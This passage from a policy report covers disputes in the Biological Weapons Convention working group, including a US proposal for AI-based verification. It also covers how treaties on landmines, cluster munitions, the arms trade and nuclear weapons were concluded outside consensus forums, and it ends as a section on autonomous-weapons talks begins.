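| Consensus | Whether the new bodies must also decide by consensus | Set aside for later |
| Annual meetings | Whether these meetings or other bodies should steer the new work | Set aside for later |
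| Verification | What future talks should cover, and whether the result could be legally binding | Almost all sub-paragraphs on topics agreed; no settlement reported on "legally binding" |
| Assistance fund | Whether donors that are not member states, such as the EU, can contribute and help oversee it | Talks to continue before December |

### How a single objection works

The Convention's annual meetings show why the dispute about consensus matters. In 2022 the members decided to meet for three days every year from 2023 to 2026, according to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). They have to adopt rules of procedure before they can hold a full meeting, but they could not do so because Russia objected to the way observers might take part.

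At each meeting since then, members have done little more than schedule the following year's work. As of December 2025, they had not properly discussed the programme's finances, the effort to bring in the remaining countries, or the secretariat's annual report since the 2022 conference. That month's meeting was due to last three days but lasted only one because Russia blocked the agenda.

Russia could block the annual meetings simply by withholding agreement on a preliminary step. The other members could not overrule it, and changing the practice of consensus would also require Russia's consent. The United States has also blocked agreement. In August 2026 it was the only delegation to hold out against a compromise on choosing scientific experts, and it opposed widening the pool of donors, which every other speaker on the subject supported.

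If members also require consensus in the science mechanism, one government could hold up a report on design tools that named its own laboratories or companies. However, states are more likely to carry out decisions they have accepted, and smaller countries value the protection consensus gives them from being outvoted. A sensible compromise would require consensus for new obligations but let experts publish their findings, with any disagreements noted, without asking every government first.

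### Transfer controls and the right to exchange

The dispute over exports arises from the treaty's own terms. States with large biotechnology industries see export licensing as part of their duty under Article III, and many coordinate their control lists through the Australia Group. Some importing states consider refusals a breach of Article X and want a way to contest them. The exporting states insist on a sovereign right to decide whether a shipment could contribute to a weapon. The Working Group discusses much of this under the heading "unilateral coercive measures", a term for economic and trade sanctions.

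Both positions have a basis in the treaty. Article III requires members not to help a weapons programme, but it does not specify who decides whether a particular transfer would do so. Article X promises exchange for peaceful purposes, but a government that suspects the stated purpose is false will not think the promise applies. Guthrie calls this probably the hardest issue before the group and says no Review Conference has found wording on it that pleased everyone. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (September 2026) likewise described transfer controls as deeply contested, in contrast to the progress on science advice.

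Design tools would make the dispute harder to settle. A buyer who is refused a machine may find another supplier, but a laboratory refused the best genome model may lose a whole method of research. A developer that offers managed access can also turn applicants away under its own policy, leaving no government refusal for another government to challenge.

A workable rule would probably have to offer access as well as restrict it. For instance, exporting states that would not release a sensitive model's weights could let foreign scientists use the model on a secure server. They could also give reasons for refusals and allow a second review. The proposed assistance fund could help poorer laboratories meet the security requirements. These measures would not satisfy a state that objects to foreign control in principle, but they would help a legitimate vaccine laboratory more than a general promise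 of cooperation would.

### The American proposal for AI verification

The United States had resisted a verification protocol for more than two decades when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal surprised the Convention's members. Trump linked it to risky research abroad, which he blamed for the Covid pandemic, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it.

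Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". NTI welcomed the attention from a head of state. Fluegel does not expect AI to solve verification, but he argued that diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening and find uses for American AI that other members wanted, such as helping poorer countries prepare their reports. That strategy depended on the administration following up.

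It did so on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event during the members' annual meeting. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists an introductory agenda that included the question "What exactly is AI?". Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control and international security, suggested that AI could help states complete reports, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks and improve synthesis screening. He said it could "possibly support eventual verification measures".

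Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher with 29 years' experience of the Convention's meetings, analysed the speech and the event in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. He noted that the United States had submitted no working paper on the idea and that DiNanno's closing remarks on verification did not mention AI. Speakers also avoided audience questions about how anyone would test such a system or maintain confidence in it. Guthrie was somewhat kinder in CBW Events. He thought many aspects were unresolved, but he took the under secretary's attendance as a sign of serious political attention.

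AI could search scientific papers, satellite images and national reports for patterns that a human analyst might miss, but Smith and colleagues point out that these sources are incomplete and easy to misread, and that peaceful and prohibited research often look the same. A system trained to notice unusual work might flag an innovative vaccine laboratory and miss a weapons laboratory that published nothing. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, are more hopeful about AI as an aid to analysts, but they too would leave judgments about compliance to people.

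Even if the software works, the Convention has no body that could receive an AI-generated accusation, hear the accused state's answer and decide what to do next. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that an AI system cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. It could build trust, though, by helping them compare and interpret the information they already share. De Vries describes AI-assisted verification as "beyond reach".

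Eleven months after the speech, the United States questioned "legally-binding" wording on verification in the Working Group. This is compatible with supporting voluntary tools but hard to reconcile with a promise to enforce the treaty. The proposal would also do little about design tools themselves. A system that scans public information might find a laboratory, a purchase or a careless publication, but it would not detect someone running a downloaded model on a private computer.

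### What members must decide in December 2026

The Working Group will hold its last scheduled session in Geneva on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA. By its end, the members must settle the open passages and adopt the whole report by consensus. Their annual meeting on 14–16 December is due to set the dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, which will receive the report.

They also have to decide how quickly the new mechanisms could begin. Meyer has warned that if the 2027 conference only starts another process, members might have to wait until the 2032 conference to put the results into effect. That is a long time in such a fast-moving field. He therefore wants the report to include decisions that the 2027 conference can carry out immediately.

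In February de Vries thought the group was unlikely to finish its recommendations before the conference, mainly because of Russian obstruction. Guthrie thought agreement was achievable in August if every delegation had the political will, and noted that final compromises usually come just before a deadline. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was also optimistic but warned that the whole process could collapse if the December session failed.

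Some delegates have begun to talk privately about using another forum. Guthrie suggests that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, is an obvious candidate. Its members could discuss investigations of alleged use without balancing them against a right to scientific exchange, because the Protocol has no equivalent of Article X. But a forum concerned with use would be a poor place to regulate models, since the aim is to intervene long before anyone uses a weapon.

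### What members could do without an amendment

Members can amend the Convention, but under Article XI an amendment takes effect only once a majority accept it, and it binds only the states that do. A new rule on design tools could therefore take effect without binding the countries whose developers matter most. Members have three options that are quicker than an amendment.

States parties could agree on how to interpret the existing text. The Convention does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, but later Review Conferences agreed, without amending the treaty, that Article I covers use as well. The 2027 conference could agree that using a model to design an agent for hostile purposes counts as development, and that knowingly supplying a model or related services to a weapons programme counts as assistance. Few governments could openly oppose either statement. An agreement on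 when open release becomes assistance would be more useful but much harder to reach, because it would affect lawful research and the commercial interests of the main countries and companies developing these models.

Scientific advice could inform later decisions. In August members provisionally agreed that the science mechanism would report every year, with a five-year compilation for each Review Conference, and that it could set up temporary working groups. One group could study which models and datasets create serious hazards, and how well data exclusion and managed access reduce them. Its findings would not be binding, but national regulators could use them, especially in countries with few specialists. For this to work, the experts would need access to companies' private models, and members would have to trust government nominees.

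National law is the strongest of the three, because Article IV already creates a binding duty that each member can carry out without anyone's permission. A government could make synthesis screening compulsory, require tests before the release of high-risk models, and criminalize providing design services for a weapon. The treaty does not specify which measures are "necessary", so another government could do far less and still claim to comply. A Review Conference could narrow that freedom by describing the minimum it expects for design tools.

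The members' record on reporting suggests that the results would be uneven. The Convention calls for each member to submit an annual confidence-building report on matters such as laboratories, vaccine production and national laws. Smith and colleagues found that only 60 of the 189 members had submitted one every year since 2020, and that 35 had never submitted one. They attribute the gaps mainly to a shortage of staff and administrative capacity, and less to political resistance.

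Separately, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Of the 193 UN members, 185 have filed the required first report, but only 38 have submitted a plan of action. Many governments that accepted a new understanding on design tools would therefore need help drafting laws and training officials before it affected their laboratories. The cooperation mechanism could pay for some of that help, if the convention's members agree to create it.

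## Treaties made outside consensus: landmines, cluster munitions, arms transfers and nuclear weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention works by consensus, so any member can block action and the others cannot override it. When consensus forums failed to produce treaties on other weapons, governments sometimes negotiated them elsewhere. Between 1997 and 2017 they concluded four this way, on landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and nuclear weapons. Willing governments organised their own conferences for the first two. For the other two, supporters turned to the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. All four treaties are in force, but the United States, Russia and India belong to none of them.

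### Landmines: fourteen months from invitation to signature

The older law on landmines came from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members regulate particular weapons by consensus. Its landmine protocol restricted the use of mines only "where feasible", which, according to a UNODA paper on the later ban, put military needs ahead of civilian lives. Non-governmental organisations began discussing the problem around 1991, and six of them founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992.

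CCW members reviewed the protocol in 1995 and 1996 but agreed only to tighter restrictions. During those talks an Austrian diplomat, Werner Ehrlich, became so frustrated that he drafted a complete ban himself. His text had no official standing, but it contained most of what Austria later proposed formally.

Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. To prepare, Austria hosted talks on its draft in February 1997, Germany held a meeting on verification in April, and Belgium organised a larger conference in June. According to an introduction to the treaty on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal website, 154 countries attended the Belgian conference but only 97 signed its closing declaration, which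 called for formal negotiations in Oslo on the Austrian text. Only governments that endorsed that aim could take a full part in the negotiations, so those that opposed a ban could observe the talks but not block them.

At the Oslo conference, the United States asked for several changes to the draft treaty, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. The other governments could refuse and still adopt a treaty because the conference could decide by a two-thirds vote. Under the CCW's consensus rule, they would have had to accept the changes or end without a treaty. The conference concluded the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September 1997, and 122 governments signed it in Ottawa that December, according to *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, from Cambodia's mine clearance agency, CMAC. The treaty entered into force in March 1999.

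The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), commits its members never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. It defines these as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Mines designed to be set off only by vehicles remain lawful. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. They may keep the minimum number of mines they need to train people in detection and clearance.

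### Cluster munitions and the Oslo Process

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode and can kill people years later, as landmines do. In 2003, Human Rights Watch and other organisations founded the Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigned for a ban. In November 2006, CCW members could not agree to negotiate one, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo.

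In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo committed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". They did not specify which munitions those were, so governments that wanted to ban the whole category could sign alongside those that hoped to keep some of their own weapons.

Norway worked with a core group that included Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. Conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. The final conference's records show that participants in Wellington sent a draft to Dublin as the basis for negotiation. In Dublin, 107 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008. Ninety-four signed it that December, and it entered into force in August 2010.

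CCW members continued to negotiate on cluster munitions, spending nearly seven weeks of 2008 on the subject without agreeing on a text. In 2011 the United States supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed many of the weapons the new convention banned. Several members of the new convention objected and defeated the proposal under the CCW's consensus rule, the same rule that had earlier led them to negotiate outside the CCW.

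### How Article 2 separates banned weapons from permitted ones

The negotiators still had to decide what counted as unacceptable harm, and they set out their answer in Article 2 of the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008). The article defines a cluster munition broadly, as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It exempts munitions that dispense flares, smoke or chaff, and those made solely for air defence or to produce electrical or electronic effects.

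The most contested exemption covers weapons that release explosive submunitions but have features intended to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". To qualify, a weapon must meet all five of the following requirements. The article does not link each requirement to a particular danger, but the links are fairly clear.

| Requirement | Danger it mainly addresses |
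|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions in each munition | Blasts across a wide area, and many duds left behind |
| More than four kilograms for each submunition | Large numbers of cheap bomblets in one container |
| Each submunition detects and engages a single target object | Explosions wherever the submunitions happen to land |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Submunitions that do not explode on time |
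| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Submunitions whose self-destruction mechanism also fails |

The article also defines a self-destruction mechanism as one that is additional to the main fuse, and a self-deactivating submunition as one that becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out permanently. If both the fuse and the self-destruction mechanism fail, the submunition should still become inoperable without anyone finding it.

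These tests exempt some weapons that search for vehicles but not others. Some European artillery shells release two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles, and these shells meet all five requirements. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon also searches for vehicles, but each bomb carries forty small warheads, so the ban covers it despite its sensors and safety features.

Negotiators could have set a maximum failure rate instead. The United States preferred that approach and promised in 2008 that after 2018 it would not use cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. The Pentagon dropped that deadline in 2017. A failure rate measures the harm more directly, but the result depends heavily on the test. The maker of the M85, a submunition with a self-destruction mechanism, claimed that about 1% failed. Surveys in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war found a rate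 nearer 10%, which helped discredit both the percentage and the idea that one safety device was enough.

Article 2 therefore uses the weapon's construction as a substitute for its effects. An official can count and weigh the submunitions and look for the required parts without predicting how an army will use them. But a weapon can meet every requirement and still perform badly in mud or dense vegetation, and the article has no separate performance test. This approach also suited governments that already owned the permitted shells. It works partly because a shell stays as its maker built it, unlike an AI model that users can retrain.

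### Two treaties that went through the General Assembly

The campaign for an Arms Trade Treaty began in the 1990s among civil society groups and Nobel Peace Prize winners (UNODA, 2013). They wanted exporting governments to approve a sale only after considering what the buyer would do with the weapons. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom sponsored the General Assembly resolution that started official work in 2006.

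Unlike the landmine and cluster munitions negotiators, supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty stayed within the UN and accepted a consensus rule for the negotiating conferences. A conference in July 2012 ended without agreement. At the next, held from 18 to 28 March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked adoption of the text, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Votes to Adopt Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). Supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Angola and Cape Verde later told the UN they had meant to vote in favour.

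The vote took only five days to arrange because the negotiation was essentially finished. But the concessions delegates had made while seeking consensus stayed in the text after consensus failed. Amnesty International's *UN puts human rights at heart of historic Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) acknowledges, for example, that several provisions do not fully cover ammunition. The treaty applies to eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms. Governments must refuse exports they know would be used for genocide or certain other grave crimes, and otherwise assess the risk that a sale would contribute to serious abuses. Russia, China and India abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020.

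Two existing forums offered supporters of a nuclear ban little prospect of a treaty. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's main negotiating body for arms control, works by consensus and has not completed a treaty since 1996. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document in 2015. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. Doctors, relief workers and survivors spoke there, and the discussion shifted from deterrence to whether anyone could treat the wounded.

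Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort to turn that discussion into negotiations, with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons as their main civil society partner. The General Assembly voted in December 2016 to open the negotiations. None of the nuclear-armed states took part. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

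The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and hosting those of another country, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Members must also help people harmed by nuclear use or testing and take measures to clean up contaminated land under their control.

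### The devices that made agreement possible

The landmine and cluster munitions negotiations were open to any government that first accepted their purpose. This condition produced stronger texts than the Arms Trade Treaty, because negotiators did not have to win over determined opponents. It also meant that many of the countries with the most weapons did not help draft the rules and had little reason to accept them.

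Setting a deadline made it harder for opponents to win by delaying. When Axworthy named a date for the signing ceremony, officials who wanted more study had to explain publicly why they would not be there. The Oslo Declaration had a similar effect in 2007. Both groups of governments could promise a date only because opponents could not stop them from keeping it.

Three of the treaties also forbid reservations, which are statements a government makes on joining to exempt itself from part of a treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty allows reservations that are compatible with its purpose. A ban without reservations is simple to explain and applies equally to every member, but a government that cannot accept one provision has to stay out entirely. The United States might have joined the Mine Ban Treaty with an exception for Korea, but other countries might then have demanded exceptions for their own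 borders, so the negotiators had some reason to refuse.

These treaties needed few ratifications to enter into force, and none required any particular country to ratify. By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 named countries to ratify. The General Assembly adopted it by vote in 1996, after India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, but it is still not in force because of that requirement.

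| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Arms trade | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked forum | CCW | CCW | UN treaty conference | Conference on Disarmament |
| Way out | Separate conferences | Separate conferences | General Assembly vote on the finished text | General Assembly vote to open talks |
| Adoption | September 1997 | May 2008 | April 2013 | July 2017 |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
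| Reservations | None | None | Some | None |
| Entry into force | March 1999 | August 2010 | December 2014 | January 2021 |
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 | More than 110 | 75 |

Survivors gave the campaigns an authority that governments found hard to dispute. People who had lost legs to mines could describe the consequences better than an officer who might know more about their tactical use. The preamble to the Mine Ban Treaty reflects this by referring to weapons that "kill or maim hundreds of people every week". The cluster munitions treaty went further and counted affected families and communities as victims, with a right to medical care, rehabilitation and help in returning to work. Campaigners still rely on testimony. ICBL-CMC, the joint body of the two campaigns, published survivors' life stories around the cluster munitions treaty's review conference in Laos in September 2026.

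The Mine Ban Treaty kept majority voting after it took effect. A member that suspects another of a breach can request an explanation, due within 28 days, and take an unsatisfactory answer to the full membership. Members should try to reach consensus, but a majority can send a mission of up to nine experts on 72 hours' notice. The suspected country must give the experts access to relevant places, subject to arrangements to protect secrets and private rights. A complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, goes to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

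### What the bans have changed

The clearest evidence is the destruction of members' stockpiles. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the latest Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece and Ukraine still hold mines they should have destroyed. Thirty-two countries have cleared all their known mined land.

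Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of that year's Cluster Munition Monitor, counts 1.49 million cluster munitions destroyed, containing 179 million submunitions. No treaty member now declares any stocks left to destroy. Six members keep a few live munitions for training and research. Germany keeps the most, with 50 munitions and 3,150 submunitions.

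Most of these figures come from reports by the campaigns that helped create the treaties. The campaigns want the bans to succeed, but they also publish violations by treaty members, and governments submit much of the stockpile data. However, only about half the members of the cluster munitions treaty regularly submit the annual updates it requires.

Members have also mostly changed their behaviour. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by a member since 2008. The least certain case is Mali, a member where someone used them in May 2026, but investigators could not establish who. Before the treaty, at least 15 countries had supplied cluster munitions to 60 or more others. Handicap International knows of no member that has done so since 2010, apart from transfers the treaty allows.

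Casualties are harder to interpret. The Landmine Monitor recorded roughly 9,000 in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013, when the treaty looked most successful. The number has since climbed to at least 6,929 in 2025, and Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that 1,955 of those people died. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for half the 2025 total. In Syria the increase came largely from people returning home to contaminated land after the civil war. The count includes vehicle mines and other explosives left behind by war, so it does not directly measure the harm done by the weapons the treaty bans.

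Cluster munitions caused at least 1,063 casualties in 2025, 946 from attacks and the rest from munitions that had failed to explode earlier. The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* calls this the third-highest annual toll on record. All the attacks that caused casualties took place in Ukraine and Myanmar, which are outside the treaty. A treaty can protect people from its members' weapons, but most of these victims were living through wars between parties that had never accepted the ban.

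The Arms Trade Treaty has the least clear record. Many European exporters already had similar rules when it took effect, so they might have refused the same licences without it. Courts have occasionally applied the treaty. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court relied partly on it when ordering the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel, though the country's Supreme Court later returned the decision to ministers. Large sales to countries at war have continued, and no study has convincingly isolated its effect on the arms trade, which was worth about $70 billion a year when countries voted on the treaty.

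### Whether stigma reaches countries that stay out

Supporters argue that a ban can influence countries that refuse to join. Once most governments treat a weapon as unacceptable, its remaining users have to justify using it, allies hesitate to buy or store it, and investors worry about their own reputations.

For about fifteen years American behaviour seemed to support the argument. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it hardly used antipersonnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 it adopted a policy limiting their use to Korea. In 2008 the Pentagon still said cluster munitions had "clear military utility", in a policy review quoted by Common Dreams (2010). Yet in 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced it would stop making them because political opposition had made sales difficult. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had also stopped.

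Recent events have undone much of this. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make new ones for the United States. Three months later the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty. Only Russia also voted against it, while 138 countries voted in favour, including 25 that had not joined the treaty.

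The Trump administration has also lifted earlier American limits on landmines. Some press reports count the United States among recent users because of evidence from Iran in March 2026. But the Landmine Monitor passage quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* concerns anti-vehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover, and describes their use by American forces as possible.

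Arms shipments have also put members under pressure. In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. One of the companies involved would be Bulgarian, and Bulgaria belongs to the treaty, which forbids members to transfer the weapons or help others use them. If the delivery goes ahead, the Bulgarian government will have to choose between enforcing the ban and helping Ukraine.

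Even so, governments rarely ignore the stigma entirely. Russia maintains that cluster munitions are lawful and that improper use causes the humanitarian problems. Ukraine says it uses them in line with the laws of war. Such statements are easy to make, but they suggest that both governments see some value in answering the criticism. The evidence suggests that a treaty can discourage countries that haven't joined from buying, making or using a weapon while they feel reasonably safe, but that it has much less influence once they think they need the weapon.

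### The objection about military value

Critics conclude that the landmine and cluster munitions bans succeeded because few members gave up much. Many had no serious military use for the weapons, and wealthier countries could replace them with sensors or precision weapons. Countries that expected to fight large land wars, including Russia, China, India and South Korea, mostly stayed out.

The negotiating history gives this view some support. Article 2 left several modern anti-tank shells outside the cluster munitions ban, and another article lets members take part in joint operations with allies that have not joined. NATO governments would have found the treaty harder to accept without these provisions. The destruction of 55 million mines is evidence against the view. Governments had bought those mines because officers thought them useful, and some members gave them up despite having dangerous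 neighbours.

Lebanon is a more recent counterexample. It had been interested in the Mine Ban Treaty since the early 2000s but cited its security situation as an obstacle. It joined on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Its circumstances were unusual, though, because it has never produced or exported antipersonnel mines and other people's mines contaminate its land. It therefore had more to gain from clearance than from keeping the option to use mines.

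The nuclear ban is the hardest test of the objection, since nuclear weapons are central to the defence policies of the countries that have them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member. All nine boycotted the treaty's first review conference at the end of 2026, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Membership is also growing slowly. The treaty had 69 members in November 2023, according to the United Nations' *Second Meeting of State Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), and 75 three years later, far fewer than the 122 countries that had voted for the text.

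Supporters reply that the treaty was never likely to disarm anyone quickly. They see it as a legal basis for treating nuclear weapons like chemical and biological weapons, and for persuading allies not to host them. They also ask banks and pension funds to stop financing the companies that build nuclear weapons. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in such companies. Campaigners had already used this approach against makers of cluster munitions, and Textron's decision suggests that it can work on a company that has other products.

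Divestment is less promising for nuclear weapons. Governments pay for the warheads and missiles, so a contractor that loses one investor still has a dependable customer. More than nine years after the treaty's adoption, the conference expressed alarm in its declaration that countries were modernising their arsenals and developing new types of weapon.

Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed to a different kind of influence. Britain had opened an inquiry into its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had expanded its compensation law for test victims during the conference. Neither decision affected the countries' nuclear arsenals. Parke thought both governments knew that victims would be a main topic. That is plausible, but veterans and test-site communities had campaigned in both countries for years, so the timing alone doesn't show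 why the governments acted.

### The withdrawals since 2025

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. Later that year five members gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty: Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). All five withdrawals had taken effect by 20 February 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls them the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The departing governments said that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had changed their security.

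Some of them plan to rearm on a large scale. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, and that Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting them to allies. Poland's order would equal more than a quarter of the mines that members have destroyed since the treaty began. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

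The withdrawal rules may have encouraged these countries to act early. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to prevent governments from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But this gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave in peacetime, because it will be too late once the fighting begins.

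Ukraine was already in that position when it announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty during its war with Russia, citing the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful, and the treaty's text supports that view, since members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances". The Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank, lists Ukraine's notice as a reservation under *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, although the treaty allows none. Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped from drones.

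Ukraine's case is in some ways more damaging than the five exits. Estonia and the others followed the procedure for leaving and are no longer bound by the treaty, while Ukraine is still a member and is openly doing what the treaty prohibits. Other members can object or ask for clarification, but few want to punish a country for defending itself against an invader that has used mines extensively and never joined the treaty.

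The landmine ban is not collapsing. Five countries out of 166 have left, all of them near Russia, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined since the start of 2025, although they do not make up militarily for the loss of Poland or Finland. No other country had followed Lithuania out of the cluster munitions treaty by September 2026, but this is weaker evidence of the treaty's durability than it seems, because Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined it.

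Destroying stockpiles has given the landmine ban some protection even when countries leave it. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012 and then destroyed their mines, so leaving did not immediately give them mines to lay. They have to fund factories, place orders and train soldiers again, and Finland will begin production about two years after withdrawal. That delay gives other governments time to argue for a return to the treaty if the threat from Russia recedes.

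## Autonomous weapons: a coalition effort on a technology with lawful uses

Campaigners are now trying to get autonomous weapons, which rely on software, banned as landmines and cluster munitions were. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that this person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is not necessarily autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

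The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the closest current test of humanitarian disarmament applied to AI. Stop Killer Robots, a civil society coalition, leads the campaign with support from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of the 128 members can block a decision. So far, the governments that want a treaty have stayed in that forum.

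### Twelve years of expert meetings

CCW members began holding informal expert meetings in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 they replaced these with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (decision text published by Stop Killer Robots, 2017). The group has met every year since.

The main disagreement was clear by 2018. That year, 26 of the 88 countries at the talks opposed the weapons, including Austria, Argentina and Brazil, but Russia, the United States and Israel did not support those 26, according to Saint-Petersburg.ru's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов остались без поддержки в ООН*. A Review Conference in 2021 only reaffirmed principles from 2019, such as human responsibility for the use of these weapons, and sent the subject back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter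 Killer-Roboter* reports that the Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, regretted that some countries had abused the consensus rule.

In 2023 members asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary declaration, so countries that opposed a treaty could help draft the elements without agreeing to be bound by them. The mandate was the group's first to last three years, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Government of the Netherlands, which chaired the group.

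### A large majority in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty have also brought the subject to the UN General Assembly every year since 2023. That year's resolution received 152 votes in favour, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a second by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). It led to informal talks in New York in 2025, which were open to non-governmental organisations as well as governments, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The third passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported a fourth in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and sends its resolutions to the full Assembly for a final vote.

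Support has hardly changed since 2024, but supporters have asked for more. The 2023 resolution did not call for negotiations, as Computer Weekly noted at the time. In 2025 the Assembly wanted CCW members to finish the experts' text with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The ICRC describes the 2026 vote as a call to negotiate an instrument.

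Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so governments risk little by voting for them. By August 2026 just over 70 states, including 66 CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text (Stop Killer Robots (2026)). That is fewer than half the number that voted for the resolution two months later, but more than the 46 governments that began the Oslo Process on cluster munitions.

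### The text of September 2026

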